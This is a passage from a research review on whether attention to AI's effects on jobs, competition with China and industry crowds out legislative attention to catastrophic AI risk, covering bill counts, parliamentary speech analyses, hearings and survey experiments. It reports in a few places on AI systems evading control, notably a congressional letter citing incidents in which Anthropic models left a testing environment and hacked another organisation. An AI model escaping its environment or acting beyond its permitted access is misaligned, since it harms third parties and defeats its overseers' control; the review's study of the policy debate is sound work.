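Most of the 147 documents commission studies, fund research and training, bring officials and companies together, or order further guidance. The Emerging Technology Observatory found that few place concrete demands on AI systems or their developers, and that provisions dealing with a risk or harm are less common than these supportive ones. Security is the most common risk, followed by reliability and safety. The most common harms are to health or safety, rights, and infrastructure. Some provisions address catastrophic misuse, including one that requires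 a review of ways to protect against AI-assisted biological attacks.

This is better evidence for the industrial image than the "competitive dynamics" row, though the picture is as much military as commercial. A law that treats AI as something the armed forces need quickly would naturally cover misuse by enemies and malfunctioning weapons, but it has less reason to impose duties on a private company training a model for the public. The pattern looks like jurisdiction capture by defense, and defense is neither of the images in the crowding-out claim. However, we can't tell from the counts whether another committee would have written the missing duties.

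The defense act was still the main route for AI law at the end of 2025. Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since the release of ChatGPT has happened there, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026). Totals for the act that became law that December vary with the unit of counting. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* lists 37 AI-related sections, while *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions, many of them meant to speed up adoption.

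Splitting the defense acts also gives them great weight. If the 147 enacted documents and the 37 later sections are all among the 684 that Hung and colleagues studied, about one federal document in five is a piece of a defense act. Each piece counts as much as a major executive order, so a pilot program for refueling aircraft would count as much as a rule binding every large AI developer.

### Topics and tone in congressional bills

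Researchers can also look for images without starting from a list of risks. On a podcast, the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Heonuk Ha described a study of 204 AI bills introduced in Congress between 2021 and 2024. Democrats sponsored about 70 percent of them. Ha used a topic model, a program that sorts texts into groups according to which words tend to occur together, and ran it on summaries of 50 to 100 words. The five groups were:

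- technology and innovation
- government operations and content regulation
- research and education
- data and digital governance
- healthcare and human services

None of the groups is about layoffs, weapons or loss of control. Training the next generation of workers falls under research and education, so the hopeful image of labor appears in part. But the method can't give a rare subject its own group. If loss of control were as uncommon in Ha's bills as in the federal documents, about 11 of the 204 would mention it, and the program would scatter those bills among the larger groups. Ha also chose the number of groups, after trying several.

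Ha measured the tone of bills by counting positive and negative words from a dictionary. More bills scored positive than negative, and Democrats' bills were more positive than Republicans', which leaned toward national security and risk. House bills were more positive than Senate bills. This fits a Congress that mostly saw AI as an opportunity, but word counts are a crude measure. A bill meant "to protect the public and ensure safe and trustworthy AI" would score as positive even though its sponsor wrote it because of a danger. The study covers bills only through the end of 2024, so it describes an earlier period of AI politics.

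### State committees and state laws

Many states set up a committee to study AI before legislating. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found committees in 31 states and analyzed reports from the 18 that had published one, nearly all dating from 2023 to 2025. The paper scored each report from 0 to 2 on how fully it discussed AI's benefits in each of nine areas, such as health and education, and did the same for risks. Across the 18 reports, an area could score at most 36 for benefits and 36 for risks. Government services scored 30 for benefits and 21 for risks, and health scored 23 and 17. No report mentioned a risk of AI in agriculture.

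Eleven of the 18 committees listed economic growth as a purpose, so the industrial image was common and had a favorable tone. Fifteen of the 18 also wanted to govern AI responsibly. Several reports treated AI's arrival as inevitable, so the committees discussed how to manage it but seldom whether to slow it down.

Migineishvili and colleagues then checked the reports against MIT's list of 24 risks, counting any mention. The state reports differ sharply from the federal documents on labor:

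| Risk | Share of 18 state reports | Share of 684 federal documents |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality and declining job quality | 44% | 5.3% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 16.4% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 11% | 18.0% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0% | 5.6% |

The levels are hard to compare across columns, because a state report surveys a whole subject in up to 100 pages, while a federal document may be one section about one program. The order within each column is more informative. Eight state reports raise job quality and none raises AI that pursues its own goals, although 48 percent of the research publications behind the MIT list discuss such AI. Of all the text studies, this one comes closest to finding what the crowding-out claim predicts.

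Jobs were only one of several subjects that the reports discussed more often than catastrophic risk. Eleven reports discuss discrimination, nine discuss a lack of transparency, eight discuss privacy, and eight discuss false information. Any of these could have displaced loss of control, if anything did. The committees' mandates and the people they consulted may explain more. Wisconsin's report came from a governor's task force on the workforce and AI, so a focus on jobs was to be expected. New Jersey's committee consulted 35 outside participants, including 19 from industry and three from civic groups. These are signs of jurisdiction capture. Eighteen reports are too few to test whether the ones that discuss jobs are less likely to discuss weapons.

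*Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) is the main study of state AI bills. It covers 181 bills from 2018 to 2022 and is now dated, since it ends in the year ChatGPT appeared. Bills were classed as consumer protection if they mentioned safeguarding the public or keeping opportunities equal, and most of the others concerned economic development. A ban on software that rejects job applicants because of their names would count as consumer protection, and a commission to attract data centers would count as economic development. States under unified Democratic control were more likely to adopt AI laws, and Democratic legislators were more likely to support consumer protection bills. Economic development bills had no clear party pattern.

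They also found that states were less likely to adopt AI policy when unemployment or inflation rose, which bears directly on the labor image. In the Niskanen Center interview, Parinandi attributes this to lawmakers not wanting voters to blame them for measures that might seem to eliminate jobs. If so, worry about jobs held back AI legislation in general, including bills that promoted the technology. But unemployment in those years peaked in 2020, when the pandemic also cut many legislative sessions short, and the two effects are hard to separate with only five years of data. The study can't show an effect on catastrophic-risk bills, because they fit neither of its two groups.

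More recent laws have moved toward subjects outside the four main images. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that states had enacted 109 AI laws that year by 1 July. Companion chatbots, which act as friends or romantic partners, were the most active topic, with 14 laws, and child safety and consumer protection also grew. Few state laws address catastrophic risk, but those that do address it directly. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which compares American and Chinese rules, notes that California's 2025 law on frontier models covers AI help with weapons, cyberattacks, and models that evade their developers' control. New York's law also covers misuse and loss of control. Neither law is in the federal count by Hung and colleagues, which found only ten documents that treat AI pursuing its own goals in detail.

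## How legislators talk about AI

Legislators can warn about a risk in a speech without drafting a bill on it, so loss of control could be common in debate even though it is rare in federal bills and laws. Political scientists studying labor produced the largest count of AI speeches, which measures the labor image directly and catastrophic risk only by subtraction.

### Speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments

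Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given between January 2023 and April 2026 in 33 national parliaments, including those of the United States, Britain, Germany, India, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. They could use only parliaments whose official records separate the speeches and identify the speakers, so the sample is not random. To keep the records comparable, they concentrated on full sittings of the lower house, or the only house in single-chamber parliaments. They left out procedural remarks and anything said from the chair.

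A search in many languages for words related to AI, automation and algorithms returned 19,411 speeches, about 1.3 percent of the total. The search was deliberately broad because a later step could discard false matches but couldn't recover missed speeches. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked each speech in its original language for a connection between the technology and work, and kept 5,317. Of these, 3,076 made the connection directly, for example by discussing layoffs or wages, and the rest made it more loosely, for example through productivity.

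The model also recorded whether each speech treated AI as a threat to work, an opportunity or both, and which responses the speaker favored. It did not see the speaker's party. Across all the responses it recorded, support for adopting AI was more common than everything else combined:

| Response | Examples | Share of mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Help for firms, infrastructure, a national AI strategy | 55.2% |
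| Regulation and restriction | Worker consultation, limits on surveillance, moratoria, robot taxes | 21.8% |
| Training | Reskilling, lifelong learning, AI literacy | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours, basic income | 2.3% |

Chueri and Törnberg checked the model's coding against human coders. On 538 speeches, the model and the lead coder agreed 97.8 percent of the time on whether a speech concerned AI and work. They agreed somewhat less on the finer labels, scoring 0.89 for threat and opportunity and 0.88 for responses, where 1 is perfect agreement. A second person coded 190 speeches chosen for their difficulty, and agreement on relevance fell to 85.8 percent. This is a much stronger check than the MIT team's, which compared its models with experts on six documents.

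Parties differ little in how often they talk about AI and work, but a great deal in what they say. The table gives estimates for speeches that clearly treat AI as a threat, an opportunity or both. Speeches that treat it as both count toward both shares, so the two shares can add up to more than 100 percent.

| Party family | Threat to work | Opportunity | Most common response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | About 90% | Under a third | Regulation and restriction |
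| Green | More often than opportunity | Less often than threat | Regulation and enablement about equally |
| Social democratic | About as often as opportunity | About as often as threat | Enablement and investment |
| Liberal, conservative, Christian democratic, radical right | About a third | 80–86% | Enablement and investment |

Radical-right legislators talk about AI much as the mainstream right does, in terms of national strength and the danger of falling behind. This is surprising, because earlier research linked exposure to automation with votes for radical-right parties.

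Much of what Chueri and Törnberg count as talk about work belongs to the industrial image. They grouped the speeches within each label by subject. National competitiveness and innovation made up 37.8 percent of the opportunity talk, and productivity, new jobs and labor shortages another 34.9 percent. Fear of losing jobs or income accounted for 53.1 percent of the threat talk. Even the calls for regulation were mostly about subjects other than dangerous systems. The largest group, at 36.1 percent, concerned copyright and the protection of creative work and the media.

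Parties in government were more likely than opposition parties to present AI as an opportunity and to favor investment, even after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology, country and year. Governing parties usually control the legislative timetable, so the people who decide which AI bills get a vote lean toward the industrial image. The study didn't compare the same legislators before and after an election, so it doesn't show that holding office changes anyone's view of AI.

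### Did talk about work displace other talk about AI?

AI speeches rose from 1.06 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 percent in the first four months of 2026. Over the same period, the share of AI speeches connected to work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Multiplying these figures gives a rough test of attention displacement. For 2023, AI speeches not about work were 1.06 × (1 − 0.180), or about 0.87 percent of all speeches. For 2026, they were 1.70 × (1 − 0.338), or about 1.13 percent. In every 100,000 speeches, that comes to:

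| | 2023 | January–April 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI speeches | 1,060 | 1,700 | × 1.6 |
| AI speeches about work | 191 | 575 | × 3.0 |
| Other AI speeches | 869 | 1,125 | × 1.3 |
| Other speeches as a share of AI speeches | 82.0% | 66.2% | |

AI speeches on subjects other than work grew in number by almost 30 percent, though their share of all AI speeches fell. Work accounted for about 60 percent of the growth in AI speeches, and other subjects for the rest. So these parliaments, taken together, did not show the strong form of displacement, in which talk about jobs reduces the number of speeches on other AI subjects.

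The surge of interest in jobs could still have slowed the growth of other talk about AI, because the yearly totals don't show how much that talk would have grown without it.

The larger difficulty is that the remainder mixes safety talk with speeches on deepfakes, hospitals, schools, policing and military AI, and the search was broad enough that it probably caught some speeches on ordinary office software as well. Suppose a tenth of the remainder in 2023, or 87 speeches in every 100,000, concerned misuse or loss of control. Such speeches would have become rarer by 2026 only if they made up less than 7.7 percent of the larger remainder. Whatever their share was in 2023, it would have to have fallen by more than about 23 percent for safety speeches to become rarer. Growing interest in chatbots and children could have caused a drop of that size, in which case child protection would have displaced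 catastrophic risk, and jobs would have had little to do with it.

The subtraction also removes some talk about safety. A legislator who warns in one speech about both layoffs and systems escaping human control is counted in the work group, so the test can't detect when legislators bundle the two concerns and may understate attention to catastrophic risk. The remainder also includes some enthusiasm for AI as an industry, from speakers who didn't mention jobs or productivity.

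The totals have two further limitations. The 2026 figures cover only January to April, and a parliament's business in those months can differ from the rest of its year. The figures also pool all 33 parliaments, so those that produce the most speeches count the most. If talk about jobs did push out talk about safety in one country, growth elsewhere could hide it.

A better test will be possible if Chueri and Törnberg publish their data, as they plan to. Someone would have to code the other 14,094 AI speeches for misuse and loss of control, and recode the speeches about work for the same risks. They could then check whether safety talk slowed in a parliament after a wave of layoffs there, compared with parliaments that had none.

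### Economics, ethics and China in the early American debate

Earlier research on the United States separated several images of AI, though none of them matches catastrophic risk. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared what the public, members of Congress, and the *New York Times* wrote about AI from 2017 to 2019. It used 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI to represent the public, along with 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *Times* articles. Schiff used keyword lists to identify innovation frames (AI as a source of growth), competition frames (AI as a contest, mainly with China), and ethics frames. A tweet or article could contain more than one.

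Members of Congress used the innovation frame in 417 tweets, the ethics frame in 413 and the competition frame in 187. The ethics frame rose from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half in three years, overtaking innovation, and the competition frame rose from almost none to about a quarter. Both grew at the same time, and innovation stayed common throughout, which suggests that a new image of AI doesn't have to push out another. But members sent only about nine AI tweets a week, so a handful of tweets could change these percentages a lot.

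Schiff then tested which groups lead the others, using one set of models that compared their activity within the same week and another that used each group's activity in earlier weeks to predict what the others would do. When the public tweeted about AI unusually often (one standard deviation above normal), Congress posted about 22 percent more tweets than usual. Congress had little effect on the public, at about 2 percent. More coverage in the *Times* was associated with about 13 percent more tweets from Congress.

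How far the public led Congress depended on the subject. The effect on Congress was 20 percent and statistically significant for innovation, 13 percent for ethics, which could have been chance, and close to zero for competition. Schiff suggests that members may take their view of the contest with China from military and foreign-policy experts. If so, public worry about AI would do little to counter that image. However, people who tweeted with #AI in 2018 were often enthusiasts or worked in the industry, so "the public" here is a narrow group. Schiff also notes that an outside event could have influenced everyone at once.

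The same pattern of frames appears in the strategy papers of the period. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) covers 63 federal documents on AI from 2016 to 2020, most of them from the executive branch. Innovation appeared in 59, ethics in 57, geopolitics in 37, and all three in 36. By a count of mentions, the frames did not crowd each other out.

The ethical passages had less effect than their number implies. Nearly 96 percent of the events that the documents cited as reasons to act were technical advances, military developments or the like, and the rest were scandals, disasters and protests. Warnings about AI from prominent scientists and entrepreneurs rarely appeared. Proposals for dealing with ethical problems were often vague, and many documents justified them as a way to get consumers to trust AI and buy more of it. Ethics had become part of the industrial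 image and served a commercial purpose. Counting mentions alone would not show this, although Schiff's finding rests on a single coder's judgment.

Neither study has a separate frame for labor, and both group safety with bias, privacy and transparency. The studies describe how American officials talked about AI before ChatGPT, when few legislators had reason to mention AI systems that might resist correction.

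### The turn toward China

By 2025, competition with China had become the dominant concern in the congressional debate over AI, according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), which compares two Senate hearings. In May 2023 the Judiciary Committee discussed licensing AI developers, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged senators to regulate the industry. In May 2025, at the Commerce Committee's hearing "Winning the AI Race", Altman said that requiring approval before release would be "disastrous".

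R Street, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation, welcomed the change. The newsletter writer thezvi, who fears that AI could cause a catastrophe, described it with dismay in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*. The change probably took place, since two observers who disagree this much about policy both reported it.

The cause of this shift is harder to establish. Between the two hearings, control of the Senate passed from Democrats to Republicans, and the Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's AI policy. The hearings were also in different committees, and a commerce committee is likely to emphasize commerce. Altman's testimony is better evidence, because he represented the same company both times and spoke first of danger and then of the race. But OpenAI had a commercial interest in both positions and faced a new president by the second hearing. The law review article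 *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the image itself leads to deregulation, because party leaders describe AI as a contest for national survival and then remove whatever might slow it down. The article supports this with well-chosen remarks, such as a House Republican's statement that the country is in an arms race with China. These remarks show that politicians use the image to argue against regulation, but not how many votes it changes.

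Legislators who hold the China image of AI can also fear losing control of it. In June 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix* and warned of an AI army that has escaped human control. According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, he also announced a bill requiring artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, to be aligned with human values. Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their systems. The blog post *Congress asks better questions* complains that members were still obsessed with beating China, but quotes a judgment that no earlier discussion in Congress had taken AGI so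 seriously.

Legislators bundled these issues while they were still only talking about AI. A committee created to deal with a rival power had a reason to ask what that rival would do with powerful AI, and it was then easy to ask whether anyone could control such AI.

### How many members of Congress talk about losing control?

The January 2026 blog post *What Washington Says About AGI* comes closest to a count of what legislators say about AI. It used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for public statements on AI by each member of Congress. It used another, GPT-4o, to score the statements on how seriously the member took AGI, how much they worried about a risk to humanity, and how much they focused on China.

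The search found no substantial statement on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Only about 20 members took AGI seriously, and the post lists 21: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and the independent senator Bernie Sanders. But most of the members who scored highest on worry about a risk to humanity were Democrats. Most members who had said anything about AI mentioned China, and the most conservative were the most likely to mention only China.

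Of the 21 legislators it names, the post describes seven, six Republicans and the Democrat Elissa Slotkin, as concerned with losing the race to China and not, or not clearly, with safety. The other 14 show at least some concern about safety, though in a few cases the evidence is thin. Only Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut appears more focused on job loss than on safety, and he shows some concern about safety too. Sanders, who released a report in October 2025 warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs, is among the most worried about safety. In this small group, the industrial image competes with the loss-of-control image, and the labor image seems to accompany the loss-of-control image.

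The numbers are too small and the method too noisy to support a stronger conclusion. The writer spot-checked the quotations and scores and found them reasonable, with few errors, but did not compare them systematically with human judgments. Members with large press offices also publish more statements, and members who speak eloquently about a danger may still vote against every bill on it.

Misuse has had more official backing than loss of control in the United States. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects statements by leading figures in both countries. They include a framework in which Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) warn that advanced AI could help people develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons. By contrast, a bipartisan group of four senators writing on AGI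 in the same year asked committees to define it better and assess how likely and how large its risks were. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements of concern and say their search was not systematic, so the collection shows that such talk existed by 2024 but not how common it was.

The number of AI-related witnesses at congressional hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, though these counts don't sort testimony by risk. The increase suggests that committees had plenty of room to hear more about AI, as the theory of parallel attention predicts. Congress also increasingly hears about AI from companies that sell it. Industry's share of witnesses nearly tripled to 37 percent, the largest of any group, while academics' share fell to 15 percent.

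Industry witnesses don't always bring the industrial image. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Most of the witnesses came from the technology industry. Yet in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Judiciary Committee that a sufficiently powerful AI might threaten humanity as a whole. Executives brought Congress that warning in 2023 and a call to outrun China in 2025, so the mix of witnesses doesn't fully predict which images legislators hear.

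### Warnings in 2026

Talk about losing control became more common, or at least more visible, during 2026. On 16 April a House subcommittee held an informal roundtable on AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), a news report reproduced by Rep. Min's office, describes one member's worry about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another's about fabricated sexual images, and a third's about military systems refusing to kill on moral grounds. Carrier Management (2026) reports that Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, compared AI in factories to *Star Trek*, while Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, predicted that without early action "the house is on fire" in ten years. Members could raise one subject without giving up another because a roundtable has no floor time to ration.

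The House of Lords, the UK's appointed upper house, discussed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, four times in under a month. Transcripts on Parallel Parliament (2026), which republishes the parliamentary record, show a debate on 8 January about whether advanced AI will remain controllable. On 26 January members questioned a minister about superintelligent AI, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). They debated an international moratorium on 29 January and put another question to the government on 3 February. None of this appears in the 33-parliament study, which covers only the lower house of parliaments with two chambers.

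Neither layoffs nor an accident prompted these debates. Lord Hunt, who opened the debate on the moratorium, thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* reports that about three of the group's staff worked on the British Parliament and began with no contacts there. A few people can evidently get a legislature to discuss loss of control when speaking slots are easy to obtain. A low count of such speeches in another country may therefore reflect a lack of campaigners as much as competition from other policy images.

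In the United States, Bernie Sanders combined the labor and loss-of-control images of AI. In March, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to new AI data centers. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on 3 September he called for a permanent ban on superintelligence and repeated an earlier demand for a pause on advanced AI. The following week, insiders at Anthropic warned publicly that AI could end humanity. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the alarm on Capitol Hill. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who had proposed the ban with Sanders, called the situation an emergency and asked for hearings.

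Unlike the cartoonists of the nuclear "runaway" package, these speakers tied the fear to specific demands. A letter to the Speaker published by Rep. Casar's office cites three incidents in which Anthropic's models left a testing environment and hacked another organization, and it asks Congress to find out what kind of regulation would prevent a repeat. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described only one AI measure as plausible for Congress to pass before the elections, the one on electricity costs. Loss of control had become a leading subject for legislators, but the gap between what they discussed and what they enacted was as wide as ever.

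Measuring this surge by keyword search has become harder because President Trump has ordered executive agencies to call AI "super intelligence". A *Washington Post* analysis found the phrase in one of every 12 recent posts by Republican politicians, according to EconoTimes' *Republican Politicians Mostly Keep Using “AI” Despite Trump’s Push* (2026). In speeches from late 2026 on, the phrase may refer to a system that could escape human control or to a chatbot that helps with tax forms, and a keyword count will combine the two uses.

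## Experiments on whether one AI risk distracts from another

Experiments come closer than counts of bills and speeches to showing whether one AI risk distracts from another, because researchers randomly assign who hears about which risk. The counts can't show how much attention a risk would have received if another had stayed out of the news.

The experiments on AI grew out of a dispute in 2023. Open letters from scientists and executives brought warnings of human extinction into the news, and critics answered that these warnings drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. The editors of *Nature* wrote that June that talk of AI destroying humanity suited technology companies and hindered regulation of present harms. The critics feared that attention to catastrophic risk would displace subjects such as bias and jobs, the reverse of the crowding-out claim.

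### Extinction headlines and present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim in three online studies with 10,800 people. The studies ran between February and June 2024, two in the United States and one split between the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with opening sentences, except for a control group that read nothing. One group read about existential risk, meaning that AI could escape human control with catastrophic results. A second group read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

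Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed these ratings, compared with reading nothing.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
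| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Without the adjustment, three or four would pass the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance even if all 69 were false.

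Ratings of present harms rose in six of the seven estimates, whereas distraction would lower them. Only one of the increases is statistically significant. The seventh estimate, a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, narrowly misses significance. Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one of each kind, did not find this fall. The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction and did not reliably make them less worried about anything else. In every group, people still thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than a catastrophe.

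This doesn't settle whether talk of jobs lowers concern about losing control of AI, because the effect may not be the same in both directions. People already know examples of biased software and lost jobs, so those worries may be hard to reduce. Concern about losing control starts out weaker and may be easier to reduce.

The study contains part of the reverse test, since one group read only about present harms and then rated existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi's article plots this group's average ratings but doesn't estimate the effect, which others could calculate from the public data. Even so, the headlines about discrimination and misinformation don't convey the labor image. The headlines about AI's benefits are a rough substitute for the industrial image, but they don't mention a race with China.

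### Experiments that put jobs or China first

No published experiment seems to have shown people a message about jobs or competition and then measured their concern about misuse or loss of control. The closest experiment on jobs is in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in autumn 2024. Some participants read a statement by a fictitious politician who warned that automation and AI would destroy jobs and promised to protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one, or none.

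Among participants given nothing to read, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The warning about jobs raised this share by 6.7 percentage points and the share who gave job losses as a reason by 12.1 points. It did not make people more willing to sign a petition. Two months later, a follow-up survey of 2,991 participants found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

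Battiston and colleagues collected data that could be used to look for displacement. Each participant wrote two arguments for or against intervention, and a language model sorted these into eight categories, including "security risks" and "bad for humanity". The main analysis merged the eight categories into four, which hides any fall in how often participants raised those two concerns. A fall would also be hard to interpret, because someone who uses one of their two arguments on jobs has only one left for everything else and may still be just as worried about security.

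The job-loss warning does not seem to have weakened support for regulating AI. Support for policies such as stricter rules on AI and social media rose slightly after all three statements, at the edge of statistical significance. *Causal Beliefs and the Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (2026) found a similar pattern, though it surveyed existing opinions. People who expected AI to replace workers tended to favor taxing and regulating it. They wanted to preserve jobs and slow adoption, which a legislature could do without testing any model for dangerous behavior.

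Two other experiments partly address the question. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which researchers told some of 2,440 American adults that advanced AI was coming soon. These people became slightly more anxious about losing jobs to automation but hardly changed their views on retraining or a basic income. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) measured concern about both loss of control and the replacement of workers, but it varied how human-like the descriptions of AI were, so it can't show whether one concern affects the other.

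The closest test of a competition message dates from 2019. For GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, researchers told all participants that analysts saw an AI arms race beginning between the United States and China. Some participants then read a short article in which a national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Others read one in which Elon Musk warned that the race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. A third group read the same warning in an article that quoted Stephen Hawking and appealed to common humanity.

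Participants then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China to avoid the dangers of a race, for example through common safety standards. The official's call to stay ahead barely changed either answer. Musk's warning reduced agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The two answers were almost unrelated (correlation −0.05), so most people did not see investment and cooperation as alternatives. This is mild evidence against crowding out by the industrial image. But every participant had already read about an arms race, so the control group had also been exposed to the image, and the danger in question was war.

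In more recent polls, people also accept the idea of a race and still want safety rules. In a Gallup poll, 85 percent of Americans agreed that there was global competition over advanced AI, but 88 percent of Democrats, and 79 percent of Republicans and independents, wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if development slowed. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters, when forced to choose, preferred stricter rules even if China took the lead.

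The industrial image may change which remedy people want more than how much danger they see. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China to do the same, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

### Which messages make people want to act

People can be equally worried about two risks but act on only one. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and asked 1,063 Americans which would make them most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each participant answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This method, maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they can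 give every message a high score.

Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores that were higher among Trump voters and the oldest participants. Messages about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. The gap between weapons and existential risk is another reason not to treat catastrophic risk as a single subject.

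The ranking can't show whether talk of jobs lowers concern about extinction. A message that comes last may still persuade people, only less often than the others. Each theme also had only three messages, so one message could shift the average. The average for mental health would have been close to zero, where people pick a message as best and worst equally often, if one badly received line about an AI therapist hadn't pulled it down.

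Battiston and colleagues' warning about jobs did not change people's willingness to sign a petition, which also casts doubt on the claim that jobs mobilize people. But the two studies tested different things. Trippenbach and colleagues had people compare messages, and a message can do well in a comparison without making anyone act. There was also reason for caution in their own focus groups, where participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

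Trippenbach and colleagues have an interest in the outcome because they want to build a public campaign. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for ways to mobilize the public on AI risks, and one works for Blue State, a campaign agency. They describe themselves as already worried about extinction, so they had no obvious reason to want that theme to come last. But the result supports their strategy of starting with everyday harms and extending the resulting laws to catastrophic ones.

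The strategy relies on bundling protections against different risks. Public anger over chatbots and teenage suicide, for example, might lead a legislature to require safety testing before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, and regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. Trippenbach and colleagues compare this to how separate worries about air, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy. They concede that legislatures might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving regulators any wider powers. This would be vehicle substitution, because a child-safety law would have satisfied the demand for a broader one. Their survey tested neither outcome.

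A longer message about extinction may be more persuasive than a single line. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk and discussion at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20 percent lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. The results suggest that newcomers will raise their estimates if they spend an evening on the subject, which few voters or legislators will do.

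### An experiment on state legislators

Only one of these experiments involved lawmakers, and it took place a year before ChatGPT's release. Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States in late 2021. The emails told a story, offered expert information with a fact sheet, or only introduced the think tank. Each type had two versions, one emphasizing economics and competition and the other emphasizing ethics. One story was about American rivalry with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a faulty facial-recognition match.

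Schiff and Schiff counted who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar that December. Compared with the simple introduction, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories by 34 percent, according to the journal article, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* (2023). The difference between the two was negligible. The economic and ethical versions did equally well among legislators of both parties. Offices in well-staffed legislatures responded more, as did offices in states that had not yet passed a law on AI.

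Lawmakers responded equally to the two emphases, which is evidence against the idea that they find the industrial image more interesting from the start. But no version mentioned loss of control. Each office also received only one version, so the experiment couldn't show whether reading about China makes a legislator less curious about facial recognition. And clicking a link takes almost no effort, whereas sponsoring a bill takes staff time and may make enemies.

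### The argument that worries about AI are complements

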